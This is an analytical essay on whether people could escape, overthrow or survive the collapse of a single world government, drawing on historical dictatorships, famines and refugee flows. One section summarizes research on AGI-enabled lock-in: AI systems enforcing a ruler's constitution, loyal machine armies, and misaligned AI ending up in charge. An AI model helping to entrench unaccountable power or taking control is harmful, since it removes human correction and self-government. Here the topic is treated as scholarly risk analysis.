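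The valley kingdoms depended on rice farmers, whom they taxed, conscripted and put to forced labour. In Scott's account, a large part of the hill population descends from people who fled them. Armies could cross the plains quickly but struggled on steep forest paths, especially in the rainy season. Hill farmers moved their fields every few years and grew roots such as cassava, which they could leave in the ground until needed, so tax collectors found no full granaries to seize. Scott thought that even their loose leadership helped, because a king had no chief through whom to rule them.

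The historian Victor Lieberman and other critics think that Scott exaggerates how many hill people came from the valleys, and that hill people farmed as they did mainly because it suited the land. Hill societies also traded with the kingdoms and sometimes raided for slaves to sell to them. But the argument holds even if only some hill people were fugitives, and written records mention villagers who fled to the hills to escape war and forced labour.

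Remote refuges like these hills might survive for a while even under a singleton. Life there was hard, and it offered little to a senator or a printer, who needed readers and a city. Scott says that his account makes little sense after about 1950, because roads, aircraft and telephones had let governments into most of the region by then.

Every ruler in these cases, from Tiberius to Louis XIV, faced foreigners he didn't control and had subjects he couldn't find. The records can't show how people would live with no way out, and they probably make a singleton look easier to endure than it would be, particularly one with modern surveillance. They can give a rough idea of how much people gain from having a border to cross. If Louis had also ruled England, Prussia and the Netherlands, the 200,000 Huguenots who escaped would have faced the same choice as those who stayed, and Bayle's printer would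 have been imprisoned, as Bayle's brother was.

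## Could people overthrow an oppressive singleton from within?

People living under an oppressive singleton could not flee to another country or be rescued by a foreign army. They would have to remove their rulers themselves, or hope that the rulers turned on one another. Today's dictators lose power to other members of their regime far more often than to the people they rule.

### How dictators lose power

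In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik counted the authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008, leaving out those who died naturally or left through a constitutional process such as an election or hereditary succession. Members of their own regimes removed 205 of the 303 leaders whose fall he could explain, or 68%. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratize. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16.

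Foreign intervention accounts for only about 5% of the falls of 303 dictators in Svolik's count. A ruler with no foreign enemies would still have to fear the people who bring down most dictators. But the 5% figure understates the influence of outsiders. South Vietnamese generals overthrew Ngo Dinh Diem in 1963 after American officials told them the United States would not try to stop them, and a count like Svolik's would normally treat this as a removal by insiders. Most of the 303 dictators were also much less extreme than Hitler or the Khmer Rouge, whose regimes fell to foreign armies and may be a better guide to a bad singleton.

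A coup may do little for the dictator's subjects. When Leonid Brezhnev and his allies removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, the Soviet Union remained a one-party state. A singleton could likewise survive a coup under new leaders. Its subjects might gain more from a coup that partly succeeded and left hostile factions holding different regions. The singleton would then have broken up, so people could again flee from one ruler to another, though they might have to do so during a civil war.

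Coups are common because dictators can't rule alone. They share power with generals, party officials or relatives, and no court can enforce the bargain between them. If the dictator takes more than his share, his allies can stop him only by threatening to remove him. Sometimes he wins and becomes what Svolik calls an established autocrat, whom his allies can no longer credibly threaten. Stalin, who reached this position, died of a stroke. An American-led invasion removed Saddam Hussein, and an uprising brought down Muammar Gaddafi with help from NATO aircraft. An established autocrat at the head of a singleton would face no foreign invasion, so only old age or his own subjects could end his rule.

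*Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) argues that leaders liberalize when the public is the greater danger to them and concentrate power when their own elites are. If so, a singleton's ruler who had disarmed the public and feared only his elites would tend to become more autocratic.

### When soldiers stop obeying

In December 1989 Nicolae Ceaușescu, Romania's dictator for 24 years, called a rally in Bucharest to condemn riots in Timișoara. The crowd of about 100,000 demanded that he resign. He promised higher salaries, and when that failed he ordered the security forces to clear the streets. Protests spread across the country, and the army stopped using force against the public. Within three days Ceaușescu was under arrest, and after a brief military trial a firing squad shot him and his wife.

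In August 2024, the Bangladeshi army declined to shoot at protesters defying a curfew, and the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled to India. Security forces had already killed hundreds of people.

Soldiers could refuse orders in a singleton too, and nothing in these cases required a foreign sponsor. The Romanians did have the example of other countries, having heard on foreign radio that other communist governments were falling. A refusal also works only if it spreads. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. Other commanders obeyed, their soldiers killed at least several hundred people, and Xu went to prison.

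The economist Ludwig von Mises thought that dictators had to follow public opinion or face overthrow. Caplan (2007) replied in *Mises' democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem* that Mises seriously overestimated how much the fear of revolution restrains dictators. Svolik's figures fit Caplan's view better, since popular uprisings and public pressure together account for only about a fifth of the falls he counted. But the figures don't settle the matter, because they leave out dictators who gave in to the public early enough to avoid being overthrown.

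Hasina could flee to India and Assad to Moscow, but the rulers of a singleton, like their subjects, would have nowhere to go. According to *How Tyrants Fall*, an essay on a book of the same name, two-thirds of personalist dictators, who rule personally rather than through a party or junta, end up in prison, in exile or dead when they lose power. A ruler who can't hope for exile has more reason to order a massacre, and so do the generals who would stand trial with him. The rebels could promise to spare them, but no foreign government would exist to guarantee the promise.

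### Caplan's succession dilemma

Even a dictator whom nobody can overthrow eventually dies. Caplan points out in a post on Econlib that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and that China let people resume fairly normal lives after Mao's. He thinks the short life of totalitarianism may have been an accident that later rulers could learn to avoid.

Succession is hard for a totalitarian ruler because he wants an heir who will share his ambition as well as stay in office. Caplan argued in *The totalitarian threat* (2008) that totalitarian regimes needed only a small fraction of their brutality to keep power. They used most of it to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants of their rulers. A successor who doesn't share this ambition can abandon it and still stay in power.

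The regime could try to make future leaders believe in its system by keeping them away from foreign ideas. But if its leaders know nothing of the outside world, the country will fall behind in science, industry and weapons, which is dangerous when rivals are stronger. So the regime has to let some of its best people study foreign methods and deal with foreigners. These people see that others are richer and freer, and may stop believing in their own system. Years later, some of them inherit power and relax the controls. If every rival disappeared, the regime could shelter its heirs completely without falling behind, and they would have no better society to compare with their own.

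Caplan concludes that the great political danger is movement towards world government, and the great technological danger is anything that solves the problem of succession.

The two main cases also have explanations that don't involve foreigners. Stalin's colleagues had feared for years that he would kill them. Within months of his death, they arrested Lavrentiy Beria, who had run the secret police, and later had him shot. They then made it much safer to be a senior official. Deng Xiaoping, who reformed China, had twice lost his posts in Mao's purges, and his son never walked again after falling from a window while Red Guards held him captive. High officials under a singleton would also want to live safely into old age, and some would have suffered under the last ruler.

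Foreign contact still mattered in both countries. Deng visited Japan and Singapore in 1978, just before his reforms began, and was clearly impressed by how they compared with China. Soviet officials knew that their economy lagged behind the West. According to Caplan in *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, Mikhail Gorbachev was also too squeamish for mass murder, a trait that doesn't depend on foreign contact.

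In George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the rulers forbid ordinary citizens to meet foreigners, in case the citizens discover that foreigners are much like themselves. In another post on Econlib, Caplan doubted that such meetings would seriously endanger the system and suggested that the leaders were paranoid. This fits badly with his dilemma, unless he means that the danger comes only from future leaders. A man who is about to command the army can do far more than a factory worker if he learns that life is better abroad.

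People might also stop believing in the regime without foreign countries to compare it with, because they would notice shortages if it had promised plenty. A reader of Caplan's 2005 post observed that a world despot would have no foreign enemy to blame for bad harvests or to justify emergency powers, as despots usually do. But rulers have also blamed saboteurs and minorities for their failures, and a singleton would still have many of both to blame.

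### North Korea

North Korea is the hardest case for Caplan's dilemma. The Kim family has ruled it since 1948 and passed power from father to son twice, in 1994 and 2011. Throughout, its rulers have faced South Korea, whose people speak the same language and are now many times richer. If Caplan's argument is right, the heirs should have lost faith or the country should have fallen dangerously behind.

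Living in a democracy did not make a liberal of North Korea's Kim Jong Un or Syria's Bashar al-Assad. Kim went to school in Switzerland as a teenager, so he had about as much exposure to a rich democracy as an heir could get. He took power in 2011, had his uncle executed two years later and went on building nuclear weapons. Assad was training in London as an eye doctor when his elder brother, the chosen heir, died in a car crash in 1994 and their father called him home.

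An heir by birth may not need to believe in anything, as long as he understands that he and his relatives would lose everything if the regime fell. Family rule may therefore solve the succession problem, though it means accepting whatever son is available. A reader of Caplan's post pointed out that the children of formidable founders tend to be less formidable, which is a weakness in any dynasty but has not yet brought down the Kims.

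North Korea did fall behind, and a famine in the 1990s killed at least several hundred thousand people, but the regime survived. China sent food and fuel, and North Korea's nuclear weapons now make an invasion very unlikely. On the Utilitarian Podcast, Caplan said the Kims had cut out almost all external pressure and their nuclear arsenal might give the regime "near immortality". He gave Kim Jong Un an 80% chance of ruling until his death.

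So a tyranny can pass on power for decades while rivals exist, and North Koreans would lose less if the rivalry ended than Caplan's dilemma implies. One rival power, China, even sent troops that saved the regime in 1950. Still, two successions in one small country are little evidence of whether a tyranny could last for centuries. The government also seems to think outside influence is dangerous. A 2020 law allows the death penalty for distributing South Korean films and dramas, which smugglers bring in on memory sticks. Under a singleton, there would be no foreign films or dramas to smuggle in.

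### Watching everyone

Future rulers might have tools the Kims lack. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman attribute the fall of past governments to foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, rebellion from inside, and new technologies that favour new values. The printing press, for example, helped to spread Protestantism. They argue that none of these causes has to threaten a future government that controls the world and has artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human.

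Governments already use automated surveillance, one of the tools that could help a singleton suppress resistance. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied facial recognition in China. According to ScienceBlog, they catalogued 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and examined nearly three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019. Where unrest broke out, local authorities bought more facial-recognition technology, and these purchases reduced later unrest. MIT News describes a cycle in which the technology quells dissent and helps the country innovate.

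This is evidence that surveillance can suppress protest, but it comes from only one government, which was already strong. The records of unrest come from an automated database of news reports, which misses protests that censors kept out of the news. A fall in protests also doesn't show that fewer people are unhappy. In November 2022, after years of such purchases, crowds in many Chinese cities demonstrated against the country's Covid restrictions. The police traced many of the protesters through their phones, but the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

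Street cameras also do little to protect a dictator from his colleagues, who are his main danger. To guard against them, he would need to know what his generals were thinking. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, suggests that advanced lie detection could expose dissidents and conspirators. No ruler has yet had a lie detector reliable enough for this, but one who did could test every officer before promoting him, which would make a coup much harder to plan.

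### Ruling without willing people

The rest of the argument about technology is conjecture, although some of it follows from how regimes have fallen. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman divide successful rebellions into those that the regime's own forces started or allowed, and those that succeeded despite them. Replacing soldiers and police with loyal machines would prevent the first kind. Ceaușescu might have survived if loyal drones had guarded Bucharest instead of soldiers. The second kind would fail if the regime's forces were strong enough.

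Longer lives would help rulers too, and some have tried to extend their own. Kim Il Sung, the founder of North Korea, received blood transfusions from young people. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions of dollars of public money on life extension research, which reportedly produced only a yogurt drink. Finnveden and his co-authors cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that a cure for ageing would lengthen the average dictator's rule by only four years, presumably because so many fall while they are still healthy. But that average includes dictators whose colleagues remove them. A ruler whom nobody could remove would gain far more, because only death would otherwise end his rule.

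A ruler could also leave AI in charge, and William MacAskill describes how this might work in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Whoever dominates the world writes a constitution and trains an AGI to understand it and see that it is enforced. Every military and police machine obeys the constitution and stops anyone who tries to build machines that don't. The AGI keeps copies of itself in many places so that no fire or bomb can destroy them all. From time to time, the system reloads the original copy to check that the working machines have not drifted from their purpose. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of the American founders what they meant.

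Copies could also vote. If each copy independently misjudged one case in ten, a majority of three copies would be wrong 2.8% of the time and a majority of eleven about 0.03%. But copies of the same system are likely to make the same mistakes, in which case adding more votes doesn't help. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest briefing the copies in different ways to reveal such problems. A very cautious institution could even ban the kinds of reasoning that might change its machines' minds, which would halt progress in philosophy.

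Finnveden and his co-authors are confident that AGI would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of values, and that a dominant institution could defend itself. They are less sure that the institution's AI systems would keep those values, though they think it more likely than not that it could stop any unwanted drift. They claim that all this is feasible, not that anyone will do it. Feasibility also depends on people learning to give AI systems the goals they intend. If people never learn to do this, Finnveden and his co-authors expect AI systems with the wrong goals to end up in charge, which would not free people either.

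### Lock-in escape velocity

Rulers would not need all of this at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can very probably stay in power for ten years. They use that time to make another twenty years very likely, then use those twenty years to secure forty more, and so on. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks it could begin before the technology for permanent rule exists.

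Whether such rulers could last forever depends on how quickly their risk of losing power declines. Suppose the first period lasts ten years, each later period lasts twice as long as the one before, and the rulers have a 10% chance of losing power in each. The chance that they still rule after ten periods, or 10,230 years, is 0.9^10, about 35%, and they would almost certainly lose power eventually. But if the risk per period also halved each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the chance that they would never lose power is about 81%.

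We can't tell from the record of past dictators whether power becomes easier to keep the longer someone has it. Svolik suggests that leaders may be easier to remove in their first year because they are inexperienced or have a weaker hold on power. But it might only be that weak leaders fall early and strong ones are left.

### People designed to approve

MacAskill also describes a world in which nobody would want to escape or rebel. He expects that most beings created after AGI will be AI systems, whose preferences their makers can choose, and that parents or governments may one day choose the preferences of human children too. A dictator could then fill the world with subjects who sincerely admire him, and he would not need secret police.

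Caplan argues that past totalitarian regimes used terror because people don't want to change and will do so only under threat. A ruler who could choose what his subjects want would not need threats. It is hard to say whether we should call such people oppressed, but they could still be poor, ignorant or badly treated, and they would not complain.

Schools and propaganda have so far been a poor substitute for this power. Nearly all the Russians who let the Soviet Union fall had gone through Soviet schools. People born before the technology worked would also keep their own opinions unless the ruler could alter them too, so people could still resist for decades.

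### Could the rulers still lose their grip?

Absolute rulers often don't know what is happening. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma: the more people fear a ruler, the less he can trust what they tell him. Ceaușescu, for example, called the rally that turned against him. A singleton would also have no foreign newspapers to report what its officials were hiding.

Bad information often harms a ruler's subjects more than the ruler. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials exaggerated their harvests, and the state took its share of the grain based on the inflated figures. Tens of millions of people starved, but Mao remained in power until he died in 1976. Surveillance might give a ruler better information, although people who know they are being watched have even more reason to feign support.

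Factions are harder for a dictator to get rid of. The people who protect him are well placed to kill him. In 1979, the head of South Korea's intelligence agency shot President Park Chung-hee dead at dinner. Replacing soldiers with machines would not end this problem if people still controlled the machines. A machine army that obeys one set of codes could make a coup easier, because a plotter would need to win over a few engineers instead of thousands of soldiers.

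MacAskill suggests that a future Stalin might fill the army, the police and the ruling committee with copies of himself. It's not obvious that this would make his rule more secure, because each copy might want to be the one in charge. The copies would have to care more about something they shared than about their own power, and a man who has won a struggle for supreme power seems unlikely to have those priorities.

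MacAskill accepts that a world dictator might reflect on his values or later give up power. But he thinks extensive reflection would become less likely, because a dictator would face no pressure to answer opposing arguments.

Technology can also help dissidents. The philosopher Toby Ord, in a passage quoted in an older version of the 80,000 Hours profile, mentions the internet and encrypted messages as new tools for rebellion, and allows that the balance might stay level or even shift towards freedom. But many of these tools depend on somebody outside the ruler's reach. When Belarusians protested against a rigged election in 2020, many followed a Telegram channel that exiles ran from Warsaw. The police could block the channel or arrest its readers, but they couldn't raid its office. In a singleton, the police could raid an office anywhere, so protesters would need tools that work without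 a safe office or a foreign company, such as phones that pass messages directly to each other.

### Would evolution wear a tyranny down?

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller doubts that any tyranny could be permanent. In *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?* (2022), he argued that as long as people reproduce and are subject to mutation and selection, traits that help them cope with the regime will spread. The subjects would change over thousands of generations, and perhaps become better at resisting. The ruling family would change too, because children inherit a random half of each parent's genes and seldom match an exceptional founder.

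People who replied to him thought that technology could easily outpace evolution. A regime might engineer its subjects to be docile, or sterilize everyone and decide who could have children. It might watch them so closely that slow changes in their nature made no difference. One reply compared a stable regime's control of its subjects to the way animals' bodies have suppressed cancer for hundreds of millions of years.

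Miller asked why any ruler would bother to keep a population of docile humans. If machines could do all the work, these people would be an expense with no purpose, and the rulers might let humanity disappear. That is a reasonable point about rulers who want labour, but it is no comfort to the subjects. Rulers who want worship, or who enjoy power over people, would also have a reason to keep them.

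Miller then turned to tyrannies run by AI. If the AI's values never change, he argued, it will be rigid, and its subjects will eventually find a weakness, as gazelles would against a cheetah that could not adapt. If its values do change, the tyranny isn't permanent. But an AI could keep its goal while changing its methods, as a general trying to win a war tries new tactics, so it might learn to block each new form of resistance. Miller's dilemma would hold only if learning tended to alter the goal. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman grant that it might, since human values seem to be mixed up with everything else that people learn.

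Evolution also favours resistance only if resisters have more surviving children. Under most tyrannies the opposite is likely, since the regime imprisons or kills rebels while obedient people raise families. Thousands of years of this could make people more docile. And even if Miller is right, his timescale is a hundred generations, or about 2,500 years. A regime that fell after that long would have outlasted every government in history, and nobody who suffered under its founders would have escaped.

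## What happens if a singleton collapses?

A singleton could harm people by collapsing, as well as by lasting as a tyranny that nobody can remove. After a collapse, its subjects would need food, medicine and somewhere safe to live more than weapons or asylum from the police. How badly they fared would depend on what had failed. The government might fall apart while farms, power stations and trade carried on, or food and energy supplies might fail everywhere, whether or not the government survived.

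### If only the government falls apart

By the end of 1991 the Soviet Union had broken up into fifteen countries. Most farms and power stations kept running, and people in one new country could soon flee to another outside Moscow's control. Lithuania now shelters Belarusians who have fled their government, which it couldn't have done when Moscow ruled both countries.

If a world government broke up as the Soviet Union did, rival powers and borders would reappear, but many people could still die in the process. Wars broke out in Tajikistan, Chechnya and the Caucasus, and the life expectancy of Russian men fell by about six years between 1990 and 1994. The Soviet Union also had other powers around it when it broke up. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the nuclear weapons on their territory partly because the United States pressed them to and helped pay for it. A singleton's provinces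 might inherit its weapons with no outside power to broker a deal.

In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Robin Hanson writes that a world government built on today's forms of government "probably wouldn't last long". If it fell within a few decades, many people would remember the old borders and might return to them fairly easily. If it fell after several centuries, a province might have no army, currency or courts of its own.

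### Ireland in the 1840s

In Ireland, the government survived even though the food supply failed. Ireland was part of the United Kingdom, and about a third of its 8.5 million people ate almost nothing but potatoes. When a blight destroyed the crop, more than a million people died. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, some 2.1 million people, about a quarter of the population, left between 1845 and 1855.

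Ó Gráda (2018) explains in *The Next World and the New World* that many more people would have died if they had been unable to emigrate. But the passage to America cost a farm labourer more than half a year's wages, so the poorest stayed. Ó Gráda and O'Rourke found in *Migration as disaster relief* that richer counties had more emigrants per death than poorer ones. The voyage was also dangerous. One historian cited by IrishCentral estimates that more than 80,000 people may have died on the way.

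The British government showed it could feed the people who stayed in Ireland. In the summer of 1847 its soup kitchens served nearly three million people a day, and deaths from starvation fell sharply. It closed most of the kitchens that August because it expected a good harvest and worried that free food would demoralize the poor. A June law had already moved the whole cost of relief onto Irish ratepayers, and the heaviest share fell on the worst-hit districts. Between 1847 and 1853, authorities in Britain sent 67,513 paupers back to Ireland.

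So sharing a government with a rich and well-fed region did not guarantee help from it. A singleton could send food to a starving province from the others, but its taxpayers might object, as British taxpayers did. Many of the Irish did better by leaving the United Kingdom. The number of Irish-born people in the United States quadrupled between 1840 and 1850, to nearly a million.

Even destitute emigrants could recover if somebody paid their fare. A landlord in Kerry shipped many of his poorest tenants to New York, where most arrived with nothing. Ó Gráda found that those from the area who opened accounts at a savings bank for Irish immigrants made a median first deposit of $99, or about three months' wages. The median for all the bank's Irish customers was $60. He calculates that half the money the government wasted on public works in 1846–47 could have taken another 200,000 people overseas.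 Ireland itself never fully recovered, and fewer people live there today than before the famine.

### Venezuela

Venezuela's economy shrank by about three-quarters between 2013 and 2021, while President Nicolás Maduro stayed in office and jailed his opponents. People therefore had reason to flee both hunger and the police. About one in four has left the country, according to UNRIC's *Venezuela*, a page from the UN's information centre for western Europe. NoticiaCLA's *R4V* gives the most recent regional estimate as about 6.98 million Venezuelans in Latin America and the Caribbean, including 2.84 million in Colombia and 1.63 million in Peru.

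Other governments seem more willing to take people in than to pay for their upkeep. Venezuela's neighbours let in a great many people, and Colombia alone has given temporary protection to more than 1.9 million since 2021, according to UNHCR's *Venezuela situation* (2026). But up to 2.3 million Venezuelans in the region have no legal status, and in 2025 donors supplied less than 24% of the money aid agencies said they needed. The agencies reached 493,400 people that year, 21% of those they hoped to help, according to Humanitarian Action's *Venezuela (RMRP)*. UNHCR's *Venezuela Global Appeal 2026 situation overview* (2025) states that nearly half of the refugees and migrants reported difficulty getting enough food.

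Countries further away have become harder to reach. Crossings of the Darién, the jungle between Colombia and Panama, fell from 302,000 in 2024 to just over 3,000 in 2025, partly because governments enforced their borders more strictly.

Unlike most of the Irish, Venezuelans can go home fairly easily if conditions improve. Venezuela's government says 1.2 million have returned in recent years. American forces captured Maduro in January 2026. In a UNHCR survey over the next two months, 35% of Venezuelans in six countries said they were open to returning, but only 9% planned to do so within a year, Latin Times reports.

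### The half of Rome that survived

The Roman Empire had two courts by the fifth century. The western one lost its last emperor in Italy in 476, while emperors in Constantinople ruled for most of the next thousand years. Some westerners found refuge in the east. After the Goths sacked Rome in 410, Jerome, a scholar living in Bethlehem, complained that the stream of refugees was keeping him from his commentary on Ezekiel. After the Vandals took Carthage in 439, Theodoret, a Syrian bishop, wrote letters asking his friends to look after a senator who had lost everything.

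Military help from the East did less good. In 468 Constantinople sent a huge fleet to recover North Africa, and the Vandals destroyed much of it with fire ships. Justinian retook Africa and Italy in the next century, but the Italian war lasted nearly twenty years and left much of the country in ruins.

The eastern Roman Empire helped the west most with its recovery, though very slowly. Justinian's lawyers condensed centuries of Roman law into a code, and scholars in Bologna began teaching from it in the late eleventh century. Napoleon's lawyers later drew on it for a code that spread across Europe. A region that keeps its libraries and schools can help others rebuild long after it has failed to rescue them. If the whole world collapsed, people would have to rebuild from whatever books and skills happened to survive.

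### Ten states or one

Suppose the world has ten states with equal populations, and each independently has a 10% chance of collapsing this century. On average, one collapses and a tenth of humanity is lost. A single world state with a 10% chance of collapse has the same average loss, because there is a 10% chance that everybody is lost.

If each of ten states has an independent 10% chance of collapsing in a century, the chance that all ten survive is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so there is a 65% chance that at least one collapses. The chance that all ten collapse is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. A single world state with the same risk has a 10% chance of collapsing, but if it does, nobody is left to send food or take in refugees. Engineers call this common-mode failure, in which many parts fail at once because they depend on the same thing. Bostrom's remark about eggs in one basket is based on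 this arithmetic.

But real states share risks. They trade food and fuel, borrow from the same banks and are exposed to the same diseases. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a shock that brings down all ten, and each state's separate risk is slightly lower, so that its total risk is still 10%. The chance of all ten collapsing is then about 1%, a hundred million times what it would be if they collapsed independently.

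A world state might also be safer than an ordinary one. It could ship grain to a hungry province, and no foreign army could burn its crops. The table also includes a case where its risk is only 2%.

| World | Average share lost | Chance of any collapse | Chance of total collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent states | 10% | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Ten states with a 1% shared shock | 10% | 62% | 1% |
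| World state with a 10% risk | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| World state with a 2% risk | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The safer world state loses far fewer people on average than the linked states, but it is twice as likely to lose everyone. It might appeal to someone who mainly wants to save as many people as possible this century, but perhaps not to someone who thinks the end of civilization would be much worse than ten separate collapses. If its risk fell below 1%, it would also be less likely than the linked states to lose everyone.

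These figures treat everyone in a collapsed state as lost, but many of the Irish survived because other places took them in. Suppose collapse kills half the people in a state that gets no help, and a quarter if its neighbours can help. The linked states then lose an average of 2.75% of humanity, which is a quarter of the 9% whose states collapse separately plus half of the 1% whose states collapse in the shared shock. This ignores the small chance that so many states collapse separately that the rest can't cope. A world state with a 10% risk of collapse would lose an average of 5%, and would do better than the ten states only if its risk were below 5.5%.

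All these risk figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real risks. A world state's collapse might also be only partial if its regions have their own grain stores and power grids.

### Tainter on global collapse

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist and historian Joseph Tainter defines collapse as "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". He argues that societies solve problems by adding officials, soldiers, rules and public works. They tend to start with the most efficient solutions, so each new one takes more resources for the same benefit. Eventually a society has so little in reserve that it collapses under a drought or invasion it would once have survived.

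Tainter added that a society can collapse only in a power vacuum, where no competitor is strong enough to take it over. Whenever the eastern Roman Empire weakened, its rivals expanded into the land it lost, so people there changed rulers without losing organized government. In the west, no power was strong enough to replace the whole empire. Tainter thought today's nations were all in the eastern empire's position, since others would rescue or absorb any that failed. He concluded that the next collapse would have to be global.

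The first part of this conclusion now looks too strong. Somalia's central government fell in 1991, and no neighbour took over the country. Other states sent food and, for a time, troops, so Somalia was not isolated. But a country can evidently lose its government without being absorbed by another state or causing others to collapse.

A singleton would by definition meet Tainter's condition for collapse, because it has no competitor. But his theory doesn't imply that a divided world is safe. Rival states have to match one another's armies and fortifications even when doing so is ruinous, and he thought this was why the independent cities of the southern Maya lowlands fell within a few decades. A singleton could put those resources into reserves instead.

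Tainter also denied that collapse is always a catastrophe. Farmers who feed themselves may be better off without an expensive government, and the Romans Salvian described seemed to think they were. The archaeologist Bryan Ward-Perkins disagreed about Rome, pointing out in *The Fall of Rome* (2005) that the pottery and roof tiles of ordinary households got much worse after the western empire fell. Both would probably agree that a collapse today would be a catastrophe, since Tainter expected it to kill vast numbers of people in industrial countries, where few can grow their own food.

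Tainter is calmer about collapse than his theory might suggest. An article from Utah State University says global connections could let us support neighbours in a crisis or bring everyone down together. Tainter adds that "humanity tends to muddle through these things". Humanity did muddle through past collapses, but in all of them some other society was unaffected.

### Hanson on rot and suicide

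In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson asks whether a world government would decay with age. Large computer programs do, because each change ties their parts more closely together, until changing them further takes more work than starting again. He thinks laws, firms and empires decay in much the same way. Industries with many competing firms keep improving because new firms replace those that decay. A world government would have no rival to replace it, and Hanson fears that governments are already becoming more alike as officials everywhere copy one another's policies on medicine, finance and nuclear power.

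He cites *The Vulnerability of Aging States* (2023), by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, which found that a premodern state's risk of ending rose for about its first two centuries and then levelled off. This fits the idea of rot, but many of those states ended because a neighbour conquered them, which could not happen to a singleton. A singleton might therefore decay for much longer than any of them before it fell.

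Hanson doesn't claim to know that a world government would rot, and he asks whether keeping it simple and modular would be enough to prevent this. One reader replied that centralized systems fail when they control their parts so tightly that the parts can only fail together. The reader would have a world government handle global threats and guarantee human rights, and leave most other matters to local governments. That would help if the world government stayed within those limits, but central governments have often taken on more powers in emergencies.

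Hanson's other worry is central suicide, in which a world government destroys itself. Estimates of the risk depend heavily on how often we think governments become suicidal. One of his readers tried using the suicide rate for individuals, about 13 in 100,000 a year. At that rate, a government would have almost a 99% chance of lasting a century but only a 26% chance of lasting 10,000 years. There is no particular reason to expect governments to resemble individuals in this, and another reader objected that no suicidal cult has ever come close to taking over a country.

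A slow decline seems easier to imagine than a deliberate end. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson describes a government that keeps its residents contented and prevents rivals from arising while the population shrinks towards extinction. In a divided world, people in some countries or religious groups would probably keep having children.

### Would armed groups protect people or prey on them?

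Somalia is the usual warning about life without a government. A speaker in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, from the emerging-technologies think tank IEET, claims that the lack of a government there has hurt the average person more than the worst of Stalin's rule did. That is doubtful, since Stalin's policies starved several million people in 1932–33 alone. But in *Better Off Stateless* (2007), the economist Peter Leeson found that by most measures Somalis were living better in 2000–2005 than in the last years of their dictatorship.

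Leeson's comparison leaves out the early 1990s, when militias looted food aid during a famine that killed a great many people. Its results also depend heavily on the outside world, because Somalis could import goods and receive money from relatives abroad. Ó Gráda notes that during the famine of 2011–12, families with relatives overseas could often stay in their villages, while others walked to camps in Kenya and Ethiopia. Al-Shabaab, the Islamist group that controlled much of the south, had banned many aid agencies. If food supplies and trade had collapsed worldwide, Somalis would still have faced the militias, but without refugee camps or money from abroad.

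*Private Governance and the three biases of political philosophy* argues that philosophers are too pessimistic about people's willingness to cooperate without state enforcement. Neighbours often organize patrols and share food after a disaster, but they usually expect order to return within weeks. A village that cooperates well is also a more attractive target for robbers.

The economist Mancur Olson argued that a bandit who is passing through takes everything, but one who means to stay leaves farmers enough to plant again and keeps other bandits away. In *On the Origins of the State* (2020), Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra found something similar in eastern Congo. When the price of coltan, a bulky ore, rose in 2000, armed groups settled at the coltan mines, taxed the output and protected the miners. Gold is easier to hide, so when its price rose, the groups settled in the villages where miners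 spent their earnings. Households were better off under a group that had settled, even though it taxed them.

If a singleton's government fell but its farms kept working, armed groups would have some reason to protect the people who fed them. But if harvests failed everywhere for lack of fuel and fertilizer, there would be little to tax the next year, and a group with guns would do better to seize the remaining grain. Most of the guns would probably belong to the singleton's former soldiers and police. If the singleton had been oppressive, they would have spent their careers enforcing its orders.

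## Could a single world authority keep ways out open?

A world government could give most people more places to move to than they have now. A nurse in Malawi who wants to work in Norway needs the Norwegian government's permission, which she probably won't get. If both countries belonged to a federation that had abolished border controls, she could move without it. Gallup's surveys suggest that about 900 million adults would like to move permanently to another country, roughly three times the number of people who now live abroad.

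The European Union already lets its citizens live and work in any of its 27 member countries, and about 14 million of them live in one that isn't their own. A world federation could give everyone a legal right to live anywhere, which could also help refugees whom no country will admit. Someone who has spent ten years in a refugee camp might gladly accept that right, even if it meant nobody could ever leave the federation.

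### Many societies under one authority

Moving would achieve little if every region had the same laws. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep "an internal ecology of different societies". If one region ruined its farms with a bad policy, its people could move next door, and other regions could see the result and avoid the mistake. But oppressive rulers would have reason to keep their subjects from seeing or reaching a freer place.

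The philosopher Robert Nozick worked out a fuller version in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He didn't believe one society could suit people as different as Moses, Picasso and Elizabeth Taylor. In his utopia, people can form any community they like, including communist ones and very strict ones. A community may even ban books, because its members have chosen to live there and can go elsewhere. Unpopular communities lose members, and other communities copy the successful ones. A central authority stops communities from invading one another, settles disputes they can't resolve peacefully, and enforces each person's right to leave.

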